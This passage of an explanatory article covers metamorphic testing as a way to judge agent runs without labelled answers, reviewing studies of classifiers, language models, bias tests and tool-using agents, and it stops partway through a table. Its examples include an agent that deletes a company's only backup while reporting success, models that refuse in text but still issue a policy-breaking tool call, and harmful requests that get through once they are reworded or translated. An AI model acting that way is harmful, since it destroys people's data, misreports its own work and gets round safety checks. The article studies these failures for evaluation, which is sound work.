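# Metamorphic Relations as Oracles for Judging Unsafe Agent Trajectories

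## What is a metamorphic relation, and why judge an agent with one?

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software without knowing the right answer to any single test. The tester runs a program at least twice, changing the input in a chosen way, and checks whether the outputs are related as that change implies. The expected relation between the inputs and outputs of these runs is called a metamorphic relation. Software engineers have used the method since the late 1990s on compilers, search engines and numerical code, and more recently on language models. Its use on AI agents, in which a language model uses tools over many steps to carry out a task, is newer still, and little of that work concerns safety.

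### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to decide whether the system behaved acceptably, which testers call a test oracle. For a function that adds up an invoice, the oracle can be a list of inputs with their correct totals, and for a word processor, it may be a person looking at the screen. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as a predicate that accepts or rejects a sequence of stimuli to a system and observations of it. A stimulus can be the contents of a database as well as typed input, and an observation can be the state of that database afterwards. This broad definition is useful for agents because their mistakes are often in what they did to a machine rather than in what they wrote to the user.

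Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, describe the oracle problem as the situation in which no oracle exists or the one that exists is impractical to use. For example, when a program finds the shortest route between two points in a large network, it is easy to check that each leg of the route exists, but infeasible to confirm that no shorter route exists by listing all the alternatives, because their number grows exponentially with the size of the network. Language models present a different difficulty. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that one prompt can have many valid responses, so even human labellers may disagree about which are correct.

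### Checking one run against another

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) thought it wasteful that testers studied the tests that exposed an error but mostly ignored the ones a program passed. They proposed using the passed tests to build new ones, on the assumption that the program still had errors the earlier tests had missed.

One of their examples is a faulty binary search, a routine that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Given 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the target 25, the routine returns the correct position, 6, but only by luck. If 25 is at position 6, its neighbours 18 and 40 must be at positions 5 and 7, so the tester searches for those too. Both searches give wrong results because a bug makes the routine skip an element whenever it moves into the upper half of the list.

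The sine function is the standard example. Suppose a program computes sines to a hundred digits, and a tester can't easily tell whether its output for x = 1.234 is right. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, the tester can run the program again on π − 1.234 and compare the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program is faulty without knowing the correct value.

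Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review written twenty years after the original proposal, give the general definition. Let f be the function that the program should compute, X the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. A metamorphic relation is a relation

R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2,

that must hold between the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), given what f is. The tester picks some of the inputs freely; these are the source inputs. The remaining ones, the follow-up inputs, the tester constructs from the source inputs and, where necessary, from their outputs. In the sine example n is 2, the follow-up input is x₂ = π − x₁, and R requires f(x₁) = f(x₂). To run the test, one puts the actual program P in the place of f and looks at whether R still holds.

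The condition n ≥ 2 excludes checks on a single input. A sine always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 3 is certainly broken, but checking for this is an ordinary assertion, not a metamorphic relation. A metamorphic relation need not be an equality. If a database query returns every record that meets at least one of several conditions, then the same query with one condition deleted must return a subset of the earlier records.

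Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Choose a source input, for instance at random from an existing data set.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input by the change that the relation specifies.
3. Run the system on both.
4. Check whether the relation holds. If it does not, the pair is a violation.

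A person has to think up the relation, but a script can then apply it to as many inputs as the tester can run. The relation can be very simple. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues describes how Le and colleagues found over 100 faults in two widely used C compilers. They took a program, removed the statements that did not execute on a given input, and checked that the compiled result still behaved the same on that input. An earlier team had tested C compilers with different metamorphic relations and found two faults. So the choice of relation matters a great deal, and there is no general recipe for choosing well.

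### A necessary condition, not a sufficient one

A correct program satisfies every valid metamorphic relation. The converse fails. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, which presents a tool for testing agents trained by trial and error, put this in symbols:

rᵢ(x, y) ∧ ¬rₒ(P(x), P(y)) ⇒ ¬correct(P)

Here rᵢ is the relation between the inputs and rₒ the relation that should then hold between the outputs. If the inputs satisfy rᵢ but the outputs violate rₒ, the program is incorrect. Satisfying both relations does not show that the program is correct. For example, a routine that returns exactly half of the true sine satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x) everywhere, as does one that always returns zero. Adding the relation sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 would catch both faults, but the two equations together would still miss others.

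Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. A valid metamorphic relation is complete but not sound, so when an agent is tested with one, a violation is evidence of a fault, while a pass is not evidence of safety.

A violation is evidence of a fault but doesn't prove one, because the relation itself may be mistaken. The sine relation follows from trigonometry, but no theorem guarantees that two wordings of a request mean the same thing, and Terragni notes that a paraphrase can accidentally shift the meaning. If it does, the violation may be a false alarm, because the agent was responding to what was in effect a different request.

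How much a set of relations misses has to be measured. Liu and colleagues had university students write relations for small Java programs into which a tool had planted single faults. A small number of diverse relations detected nearly as many faults as an oracle did. According to the 2018 review, three to six relations were enough on average to reveal at least 90% of the faults the oracle could detect. This is encouraging, but the study tested functional correctness in algorithms with clear specifications, and it used the original, unmodified programs as the oracle. It gives no estimate of how many unsafe agent runs a few relations would catch.

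### Agents, trajectories and the trouble with labels

*AgentBoundary* (2026), a paper on the safety of tool-using agents, models a task as an instruction, a starting state of the environment, a set of tools and a hidden judge. At each step, the agent sees the history so far and either calls a tool or stops. A tool call changes the state of the environment and returns an observation, which is added to the history. A trajectory is the full record of a run, and consists of the messages, the tool calls, their results and the final state of the environment. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting risky runs, stores the record up to the final state as a sequence of messages from the system, the user, the agent and the environment.

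In a metamorphic relation for an agent, the input x is the whole task and the output f(x) is the trajectory. A tester can therefore change the wording of the request, the files on the disk, the permissions or the available tools.

A safety predicate is a simple yes-or-no check on a trajectory, such as whether the agent irreversibly deleted data. *AgentBoundary* scores safety separately from task success, because an agent can do exactly what the user asked and still cause a forbidden side effect. But its judge relies on someone to annotate which states are forbidden in each task. These annotations are an oracle, and they take a lot of work to write for agents.

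Judging a trajectory takes so much work partly because many paths are acceptable. An agent can free disk space by emptying a cache, compressing logs or removing old software packages, in any order, so there is no reference trajectory to compare with. The same command can also be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether the server's data has a second copy. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists deleted files and overwritten data among the destructive side effects of pursuing a legitimate goal. In such cases, a filter that checks the request would find nothing suspicious.

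Individually plausible actions can also combine into an unsafe outcome, as *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) observes. For example, an agent might move an archive into a temporary folder to make room elsewhere, then empty that folder twenty steps later, deleting the archive. The agent's text is also an unreliable guide to its safety, since a model can refuse in text while still issuing the tool call that breaks the policy.

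People who build safety benchmarks face these difficulties. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through screenshots for up to 50 steps. Its evaluators had to follow long, dense records, work out what each action did to the machine, and decide whether the outcome departed from what the user implicitly wanted. They used language models to summarise each trajectory before judging it. *ATBench* (2026) labels each complete trajectory safe or unsafe, and people audited the whole collection. Such an audit is feasible for a fixed benchmark, but much less so for every run of an agent that changes monthly.

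### The disk-space example

Suppose a user asks an agent with administrator access to a company's server to free some disk space. In the source run, the agent lists the largest directories, deletes 30 gigabytes of temporary files and reports that the disk has room again. The tester restores the server to its starting state and sends the same request with different wording. In the follow-up run, the agent lists the same directories and gives the same report, but it deletes a 30-gigabyte archive that was the only backup of the company's database.

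Both runs succeed at the task, and their final messages might be identical, so a tester who scored only success would see no difference. Nor can the tester require the two trajectories to match step by step, because harmless runs differ too. The tester needs to compare some aspect of behaviour that a rewording should not change, such as the set of directories in which the agent deleted anything. The source run deleted files in the temporary directory and the follow-up run deleted files in the backup directory, so the pair violates the relation.

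The choice of aspect to compare determines how much the tester still relies on an oracle. If the tester already has a check that recognises the loss of an only backup, that check is enough to flag the follow-up run, and the source run adds only that the space was available elsewhere. Comparing directories requires no such check, so it can reveal a deletion that nobody had thought to forbid. However, it will also flag pairs in which the agent cleared two different worthless caches.

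The violation does not identify the faulty run, because the comparison is symmetrical. The temporary files may have belonged to a job that was still running, and the archive may have been obsolete. Someone has to look, or apply a written rule or a model judge (a language model asked to decide whether a trajectory was safe). A single pair also does not establish that the wording made the difference, because an agent may act differently on two runs of the same request. If the agent had deleted the backup both times, the relation would have held, so it does not detect consistently unsafe behaviour.

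Rewording is only one possible change. The example also yields relations of other kinds:

- An invariance relation requires some aspect of behaviour to stay the same: rewording the request must not change where the agent deletes files.
- A directional relation requires behaviour to move one way only: if the server holds more temporary files that are safe to delete, the agent must not destroy more irreplaceable data than before.
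- A dependence relation requires behaviour to change when something it should depend on is removed: if the agent deleted old backups because the user had approved it, it must leave them alone once the tester takes the approval out of the request.

Versions of these already exist for other systems and other purposes. Gross and colleagues give a directional example for an agent that lands a simulated spaceship: when gravity increases, the agent should use more thrust. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) tests agents that plan physical tasks. One of its relations is an invariance: cosmetic changes to a scene should leave the best plan unchanged. A violation means the plan is wasteful, not dangerous. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Xing and colleagues, who defined seven relations for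 whether a language model's safety behaviour stays consistent when its input changes, but they tested models, not agents acting on an environment. Terragni lists relations for agentic systems as an open research problem and gives one example, which also checks the answer: it should stay the same when the system calls its agents in a different order.

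## What has the method found in machine-learning systems?

Most of the evidence on metamorphic testing of AI comes from systems that return one output per input, such as a label, a steering angle or a short answer. Testers have found a great deal of inconsistent behaviour in these systems, but the share that was actually faulty varies widely. It depends largely on whether the relation being tested follows from mathematics or is only a reasonable expectation.

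### Classifiers and driving systems

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new items. Nobody can list its correct outputs in advance, because the reason for running it is to find them. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Murphy et al., 2008) proposed instead testing mathematical properties that every correct implementation of the learning algorithm must share. *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software* (Hasan, 2009) lists the changes Murphy and colleagues described: shuffling the data, reversing its order, adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, and removing or adding data.

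K-nearest neighbours labels a new item by a vote among the k examples most similar to it. If a tester adds 5 to every value in both the examples and the new item, the distances stay the same, so the label must too. Shuffling the examples must not change the label either, unless two are equally distant from the new item and the program breaks the tie by position. The same group later tested real programs for k-nearest neighbours and for naive Bayes, a classifier built on simple probability rules, and found defects. They also planted bugs in the code to measure how well the relations caught them.

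A violation of this kind almost proves that the code contains an error, and testers can find it without labels. However, the test checks only whether the code implements the algorithm correctly, and a correct implementation of k-nearest neighbours can still mislabel half of its inputs.

Nothing in the mathematics of a neural network guarantees that it steers the same way in rain as in sunshine, but people expect it to do so, at least roughly. DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues published in 2018, turned this expectation into tests for networks that steer a car from camera images. It added synthetic rain and fog, blurred the images or changed their brightness, and found thousands of erroneous steering decisions. Small differences in steering are harmless, so the tests allowed a tolerance based on the network's average error on the original images. Computing that error required labelled steering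 angles, so the tests still relied on ground truth.

Zhou and Sun (2019) tested the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that detects obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner. Their relation was directional, requiring that stray points outside the driving area not reduce the number of obstacles detected inside it. Adding ten random points broke the relation in 27 of 1,000 cases, and Baidu's developers acknowledged that this could happen. The test provided evidence about safety without needing labels, but an obstacle that vanished may have been a false detection.

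The systems tested in both studies are long out of date. Recent work on driving has focused largely on producing relations automatically. Zheng and colleagues describe AutoMT, which uses three language-model agents: one extracts relations from written traffic rules, one analyses a driving scene, and one generates a photorealistic follow-up scene. Another team had language models propose relations for the driving simulator CARLA, restricted the relations to predefined patterns, and asked experts to review the results. The survey reports that this work exposed defects in whole driving systems, but it does not report how many violations were real.

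*From Principles to Practice*, a paper on responsible AI for satellite images of farmland, reports tests of a model that interprets these images. The tests covered four relations, with 5,000 pairs of inputs for each. The model did worst on a relation requiring its output to move in one direction as a standard measure of vegetation rises, violating it in 47.2% of cases despite strong overall accuracy. It violated the other three relations in 9% to 21% of cases.

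The developers then trained the model on altered images and added a fixed rule that forced its output to respect the vegetation relation. The overall violation rate fell from 24.1% to 3.8%. This improved the product, but the vegetation relation is now of little use as a test, because the rule makes it hold regardless of what the model has learned.

### Half a million tests of language models

With language models, the relation is usually an expectation about meaning. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. The most common kind is an invariance relation, under which the answer should stay the same when a tester misspells a word, swaps in a synonym or adds an irrelevant sentence.

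They implemented 36 of the relations and ran them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which are now old models. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things, so the results concern reliability rather than safety. Of 561,267 groups of related inputs, 18% violated the relation. GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate at 14% and Hermes 2 the highest at 21%, but rates varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%.

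Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, a paper on the testing tool itself, give an example from GPT-4o. The model received a passage stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque. The question was which geological features glaciers form, and the prompt told the model to use only the passage and to answer "unknown" if it couldn't tell. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown". After the tool had inserted some random spaces, it answered "cirque". (Glaciers do carve cirques, as it happens, but that isn't in the passage.)

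Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They drew three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, however often the relation failed, so the 62% is not the share of real faults among all violations. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% across individual relations and tasks. This is about as bad as in earlier work on translation and question answering, which reported rates of up to 57%.

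Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, which a model could reasonably misread. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The tool used a small language model to score whether two answers meant the same thing, and it often failed to match "unknown" with a longer reply that also meant "unknown". It also treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting answers about Charles I and Charles II, though both are true.

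Rerunning the tests does not separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violating groups nine more times, and 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, so most violations were not random. But among the hand-checked violations, false alarms failed all ten times about as often as real faults did (23% against 21%). Of the violations caused by the change to the input, 46% failed every time, since rerunning a test does not fix a garbled question.

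The inputs came from data sets with known answers. The relations did not use these answers, but Cho and colleagues did, to compare the two ways of testing:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

(The shares are of all test groups and add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the groups, and the relation still held in nearly three quarters of those. A model that gets a question wrong tends to get the altered question wrong in the same way.

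Cho and colleagues also count the 11% of groups that violated the relation although the original answer was right as faults that labelled data missed, which seems generous. Some of them are false alarms, and under an invariance relation the known answer also applies to the altered question, so a tester with labels could have checked both answers. The stronger argument for the method is that it works on unlabelled text, which saves the work of labelling.

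### Relations that follow from logic

One way to reduce the many false alarms caused by loose rewording is to use changes that provably preserve meaning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on logic puzzles in *LGMT*. Each puzzle gives some premises and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. Their system stores each puzzle in symbolic form, rewrites it by a law of logic, and then translates it back into English. For example, "all birds can fly" becomes "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Ordinary word swaps are riskier. If "my car has four wheels" becomes "my vehicle has four wheels", it no longer follows that the speaker owns a car.

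Zhou and colleagues ran 3,091 pairs on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Between 21% and 29% of the pairs violated the relation, depending on the model. Changes to the list of premises, such as reordering or repeating them, caused a violation in 16% of cases. Replacing meaningful names with abstract symbols caused violations about twice as often, as did altering the form of the conclusion, for instance by adding "or five times five equals one".

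An audit of 360 violations found five false alarms (1.4%). But another language model, GPT-5.4, screened the sample first, and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged, so they would have missed any bad translation that it overlooked. The task also helps keep the rate low, because two outputs are easy to compare when only three answers are permitted. Grounding the relations in logic probably cuts false alarms a lot compared with the 38% that Cho and colleagues found, but the two figures come from very different audits.

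Zhou and colleagues used the known answers to the puzzles only to measure accuracy, not to detect violations. Their results are a reason not to rank models by violation rate. When they told DeepSeek Reasoner to work step by step, its violation rate rose from 21% to 29%, but its accuracy on the original puzzles also rose, from 62% to 72%. The share of pairs that it got wrong without any inconsistency fell from 29% to 14%. The model made fewer mistakes, but a consistency check could detect more of them.

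Edits that should change a model's answer can catch some of the mistakes it makes consistently. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs an edit that must not change the answer with one that must, such as reversing a comparison. A model that ignores the new condition and repeats a memorised result would pass the first test but fail the second.

### When nobody knows the right answer

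In the language-model tests above, a person with enough time could have worked out the answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) covers cases where people can't work out the right answer or where it is disputed. The paper describes its approach as an instance of metamorphic testing.

The clearest case is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It scores each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and no person can say what the score should be. But if there are no pawns and no castling, rotating the board doesn't change the game, so the score must stay the same. It must also stay the same if the two players swap positions, or after a player makes the only legal move. Playing the engine's recommended move should barely change the score.

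Leela was consistent most of the time. Its score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the 200,000 positions that Fluri and colleagues rotated or reflected, and in 0.01% of the 400,000 in which the players exchanged positions. Some failures were drastic, though. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black, then cut Black's estimated chance of winning from 68% to 0% once the rook had moved. The move allowed White to force checkmate.

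Random sampling is an inefficient way to find failures this rare, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which starts from the positions with the largest inconsistencies and keeps varying them. It found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. Giving the engine eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

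Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events that had not happened yet. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to one. GPT-4's answers missed that total by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases, and its forecasts shifted by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases when only the wording changed. On a harder check that used Bayes' rule to relate four probabilities about two events, it failed 58.8% of the time. After repeating identical questions instead of paraphrasing them, the researchers attributed less than a fifth of the large violations to randomness.

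A prompt that made GPT-4 consider each question together with its opposite cut the first kind of violation from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations due to wording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. With GPT-3.5, the first kind fell from 52.6% to 37.1%, while violations due to wording rose from 30.8% to 41.3%. So reducing violations of one relation does not necessarily make a model more consistent in general.

The bail experiment is the closest to a question of safety. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, along with ten variants of each that were clearly better or worse. The relation is directional: a worse record must not help the suspect. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Such a violation shows that something is wrong even when the right decision is unknown, but not whether the model would have released someone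 dangerous or jailed someone who should have gone home.

### Bias, with a model judge

*Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (Salimian, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models still decline to take sides when a loaded question is changed. The study applied six changes to 385 questions comparing social groups. Four added a sentence before the question, one reversed the attribute, and one swapped the order of the groups. The smallest Llama model tested refused to generalise when asked whether farmers or politicians are more dishonest, but answered "Farmers" when the question followed a sentence that placed both groups in identical circumstances.

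The most effective change was to put a loosely related sentence before the question, which reduced Llama 3.1's share of unbiased answers from 61.3% to 33.8%. Averaged over the six changes, all six models did worse than on the original questions, though one did so by less than two percentage points.

However, it was a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, that detected the bias, by labelling every answer biased or unbiased. People checked 420 of its labels and disagreed with 14, so it was fairly reliable on this task. The relations were useful for supplying harder questions, but they did not serve as the oracle.

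A seventh change, adding "all" before a group, as in "all disabled people", often backfired by raising the share of unbiased answers. Salimian and colleagues think it softened the tone and so masked the bias. It may also have changed the claim, because a model can reject a statement about every member of a group and still accept it as a generalisation.

In either case, the masking depends on scoring the altered questions by themselves. If a model gives a biased answer to the original question and a neutral one to the altered version, a tester who compared the two would still see the inconsistency and count it as a violation. This failure is therefore more a problem with using relations only to generate prompts for a judge than with metamorphic testing itself.

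Salimian and colleagues also used the six changes to make training data. After training on this data, Llama 3.1's share of unbiased answers, averaged over the original and altered questions, rose from 54.7% to 88.9%. The test questions were new, but they used the same kinds of change as the training data, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of change it had not seen.

### From single outputs to agents

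The survey by Zheng and colleagues, which covers work up to April 2026, includes 70 studies that test language models or systems built on them. Its passage on the actions of autonomous agents names just four:

- ReliabilityBench compares the final state of the environment after related runs, ignoring how the agent worded its replies.
- NoD-DGMT, the study of wasteful plans mentioned in the previous section, tests whether agents complete physical tasks efficiently.
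- AgentAssay adds an "inconclusive" verdict for agents whose behaviour varies from run to run.
- ASSURE tests AI-powered browser extensions, and some of its relations concern security, for example when a web page contains hidden text.

Only ASSURE has relations that Zheng and colleagues' survey describes as being about security. They searched databases for terms such as "metamorphic testing" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and also followed citations, but they may have missed work that uses the idea under another name. Still, the imbalance is too large for such omissions to explain. Zheng and colleagues conclude that most of the research tests single prompts or isolated outputs.

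Some of the lessons still apply to agents. Repeating a run won't expose a bad paraphrase, whether the system answers once or acts for fifty steps. Comparisons are also more trustworthy when they involve something small and well defined, like the three permitted answers in LGMT or the deleted files in the disk-space example.

The scale of these studies will be harder to reproduce with agents. According to Cho and colleagues, their tool needs two or three model calls per source input, which is why half a million tests were feasible. An agent may need dozens of calls for one run, and the tester has to restore the environment afterwards. Suppose a dangerous inconsistency occurred in one pair of runs out of 10,000, about as often as the larger errors in the chess positions where the players swapped places. A tester who could run only 200 pairs would have roughly a 2% chance of seeing it at all.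 Something like the genetic algorithm that Fluri and colleagues used might be necessary, but it also needs many runs.

The violation rates cannot be used to estimate danger. An 18% rate on language tasks includes false alarms, as well as mislabelled sentences and unstable answers, few of which would hurt anybody.

Finally, an agent's early actions determine what it sees later. If it opens a different directory first, everything it reads afterwards may differ, so two safe trajectories can have little in common. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest judging agents by the final state of the environment, the cost of the run, whether the run satisfied safety constraints, or the consistency of the trajectory, instead of by how similar their responses look.

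## Which changes to a task should leave safe behaviour unchanged?

An invariance relation is valid only if the tester's change gives the agent no good reason to behave differently. The tester has to judge this case by case, and an edit that barely affects the meaning of a sentence can change which actions are safe.

### When is a change neutral?

A change to a task should leave safe behaviour unchanged only if it does not alter who authorised the action, what the action would do, or whether anyone could undo it.

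Suppose that in the disk-space example the request names the machine, and a paraphrasing tool turns "test server" into "production server". The two phrases turn up in similar sentences, but they are not interchangeable. The company may let any engineer wipe a test server, while only the database administrator may delete anything in production. Deleting a directory would inconvenience a few developers in the first case and could cut off customers in the second. Engineers can usually rebuild a test server from a script, whereas the production server may hold the only copy of this week's orders. An agent that deletes an old archive on the test server but leaves it alone in production has behaved well, yet an invariance test would report a violation. (The word "test" may also suggest to the agent that someone is testing it, which is a separate problem.)

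The condition covers what the agent knows as well as the machine's actual state. Suppose the tester shortens the original request by cutting the sentence that mentions a second copy of the archive. The copy still exists, so the deletion is as reversible as before, but the agent no longer has that reason to believe it is reversible and should be more careful.

A change to a task may justify different behaviour even if it leaves the authority for an action and the action's effects the same. For example, a remark that the disk will be full in ten minutes doesn't change whether the agent is authorised to delete a file or what the deletion would do, but it does change what happens if the agent does nothing. That could justify skipping a slow check.

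To apply the condition, the tester must know something about what would be harmful, so part of the oracle problem remains. But the tester makes this judgment once per change instead of once per trajectory, and can make it before running anything. The table applies the condition to seven changes that a script or a language model can make automatically.

| Change | What must stay the same | A case where the relation is false |
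|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | Which files, accounts and machines the agent alters | "Temporary files" becomes "files" |
| Translating the request | Which actions the agent takes and which it refuses | The harm depends on local law, and the language points to another country |
| Reordering the constraints | Whether the agent respects every constraint | "Copy the archive, then delete it" |
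| Reordering the listed tools | Whether the agent uses a destructive tool | The instructions tell the agent to try the tools in the order listed |
| Changing the date format | Which records the agent deletes | "Older than 03/04/2026" means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York |
| Adding irrelevant information | What the agent deletes, sends or spends | "Last night's backup failed", so the old archive may be the only good copy |
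| Changing people's names | Whose data the agent discloses, and whose approval it asks for | The name belongs to the only person who may approve deletions |

The row on irrelevant additions is probably the hardest to get right, because relevance depends on the environment. For example, the sentence about the failed backup makes no difference to an agent that only empties caches. The row on tools is only a proposal, because none of the studies described below reordered an agent's tools.

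Translating a task may not leave safe behaviour unchanged, because it can alter the harm involved. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built CompositeHarm, a benchmark of translated harmful requests, and found that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or disappear. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated benchmarks inherit the harms of their English source, and instead derives its categories from each country's institutions, online platforms and laws. The same output can also carry little risk in one setting and be dangerous in another, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on weapons and hacking risks from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. A tester can remove some of these differences by stating the user's country in both versions of the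 task.

### Comparing where the runs end up

ReliabilityBench puts several of these changes to work on agents that use tools. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, describes a task by its wording d, a starting state S₀, a set of tools and a goal verifier v. The verifier is a piece of code that compares the final state with the starting state and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. An action metamorphic relation is then a pair (φ, ψ), where φ turns one task description into another and ψ specifies how the final states should be related. For most changes ψ is the identity, and the requirement is

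v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀),

where S_f is the final state of the source run and S′_f that of the follow-up run. The agent may take different steps and phrase its replies differently, provided that both runs reach the goal. Strictly speaking, the equation also holds if both runs miss it.

In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob. The database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300, and the verifier checks only that the cheaper one has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name. An agent that also cancelled another passenger's booking would pass, so a relation built on this verifier provides little evidence about safety. A safety version would have to compare everything the agent changed, like the list of directories in the disk-space example.

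Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran as a ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its failures. The lighter level of changes to the tasks used synonyms, new date formats and reordered constraints. The heavier level added irrelevant information, paraphrases and corrections partway through the task. Gupta also made tools fail at random in half of the main runs. A further 320 runs tested types of tool failure, bringing the total to 1,280.

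Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heavier changes, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each figure comes from 160 episodes, so Gemini failed 5 times with the original wording and 19 times after the changes. Those episodes repeat the same 20 tasks, so a few awkward tasks could account for most of the difference. Gupta also applied the changes in combination, so we can't tell which of them lowered the success rates. One of them, the mid-task correction, should not count as neutral in a safety test, because the user may be withdrawing permission for something.

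The study measures task success, and a ground-truth verifier scored every run. The results therefore show how sensitive the agents are to a change of wording, but not whether anyone could have detected the failures without the verifier. In some cases a tester probably could have. If one wording leads the agent to book the flight at 300 and another leads it to book the flight at 500, a tester can tell that one of the bookings is wrong without looking up the prices. But Gupta reports success rates, not how often the final states of paired runs disagreed. The failure closest to a safety problem occurred in customer support, where agents sometimes closed tickets that they should have passed to a more senior person, but Gupta gives no count of these.

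### Eight ways to restate a science problem

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* covers more kinds of change, but despite its title, its models used no tools and had no environment to act on. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven models 19 problems from mathematics, economics and the natural sciences, each with a reference solution. They defined eight relations:

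- identity, which leaves the problem as it is and so measures random variation
- paraphrase
- reordering independent facts
- expansion with explanations that add nothing needed for the solution
- contraction to the essentials
- an academic setting, such as an exam
- a business setting, such as quality control
- a contrastive version, which adds comparisons with other scenarios or common misconceptions

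The researchers treat the contrastive version as a control because it does not strictly preserve the meaning.

A small language model converted each answer and the reference solution into vectors, and the answer's score was how closely the two vectors aligned, with 1 as a perfect match. A response counted as stable if the change moved its score by less than 0.05.

| Model | Average score | Average size of change | Stable responses |
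|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 0.086 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 0.109 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.529 | 0.072 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.514 | 0.049 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 0.107 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 0.211 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 0.143 | 64.5% |

(The number in most of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones from the same family. Their figures support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was steadier than the smaller one on both measures. The larger Hermes model gave more stable responses than the smaller one but showed bigger changes on average.

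The contrastive version lowered the scores of all seven models, by between 0.088 and 0.449 on average. Reordering the facts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 0.171 and gpt-oss-20b's by 0.270, although the order made no difference to the solution. The academic and business settings had almost no effect on most models. It would be risky to assume the same for agents. The setting doesn't change the answer to a physics problem, but telling an agent that a task comes from the finance department may imply an approval that nobody gave.

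None of this is evidence about safety, and it's fairly weak evidence about reasoning. The score measures whether an answer resembles the reference text, so a correct solution can lose points for unusual wording, and a wrong number may lose very few if the rest of the solution matches the reference. The models answered each version only once, at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run. The test also uses the reference solutions as an oracle, although it could have compared the two answers directly.

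### Harmful requests in several forms

Researchers have tested invariance for safety mostly by checking whether a model refuses a harmful request however it is worded. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and prepared each in five forms: the original English, an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent the same texts to five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each answer contained usable harmful content, and it agreed closely with a human annotator on a sample of 185 answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that received an unsafe answer.

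| Model | Original form | Worst single form | At least one of the five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
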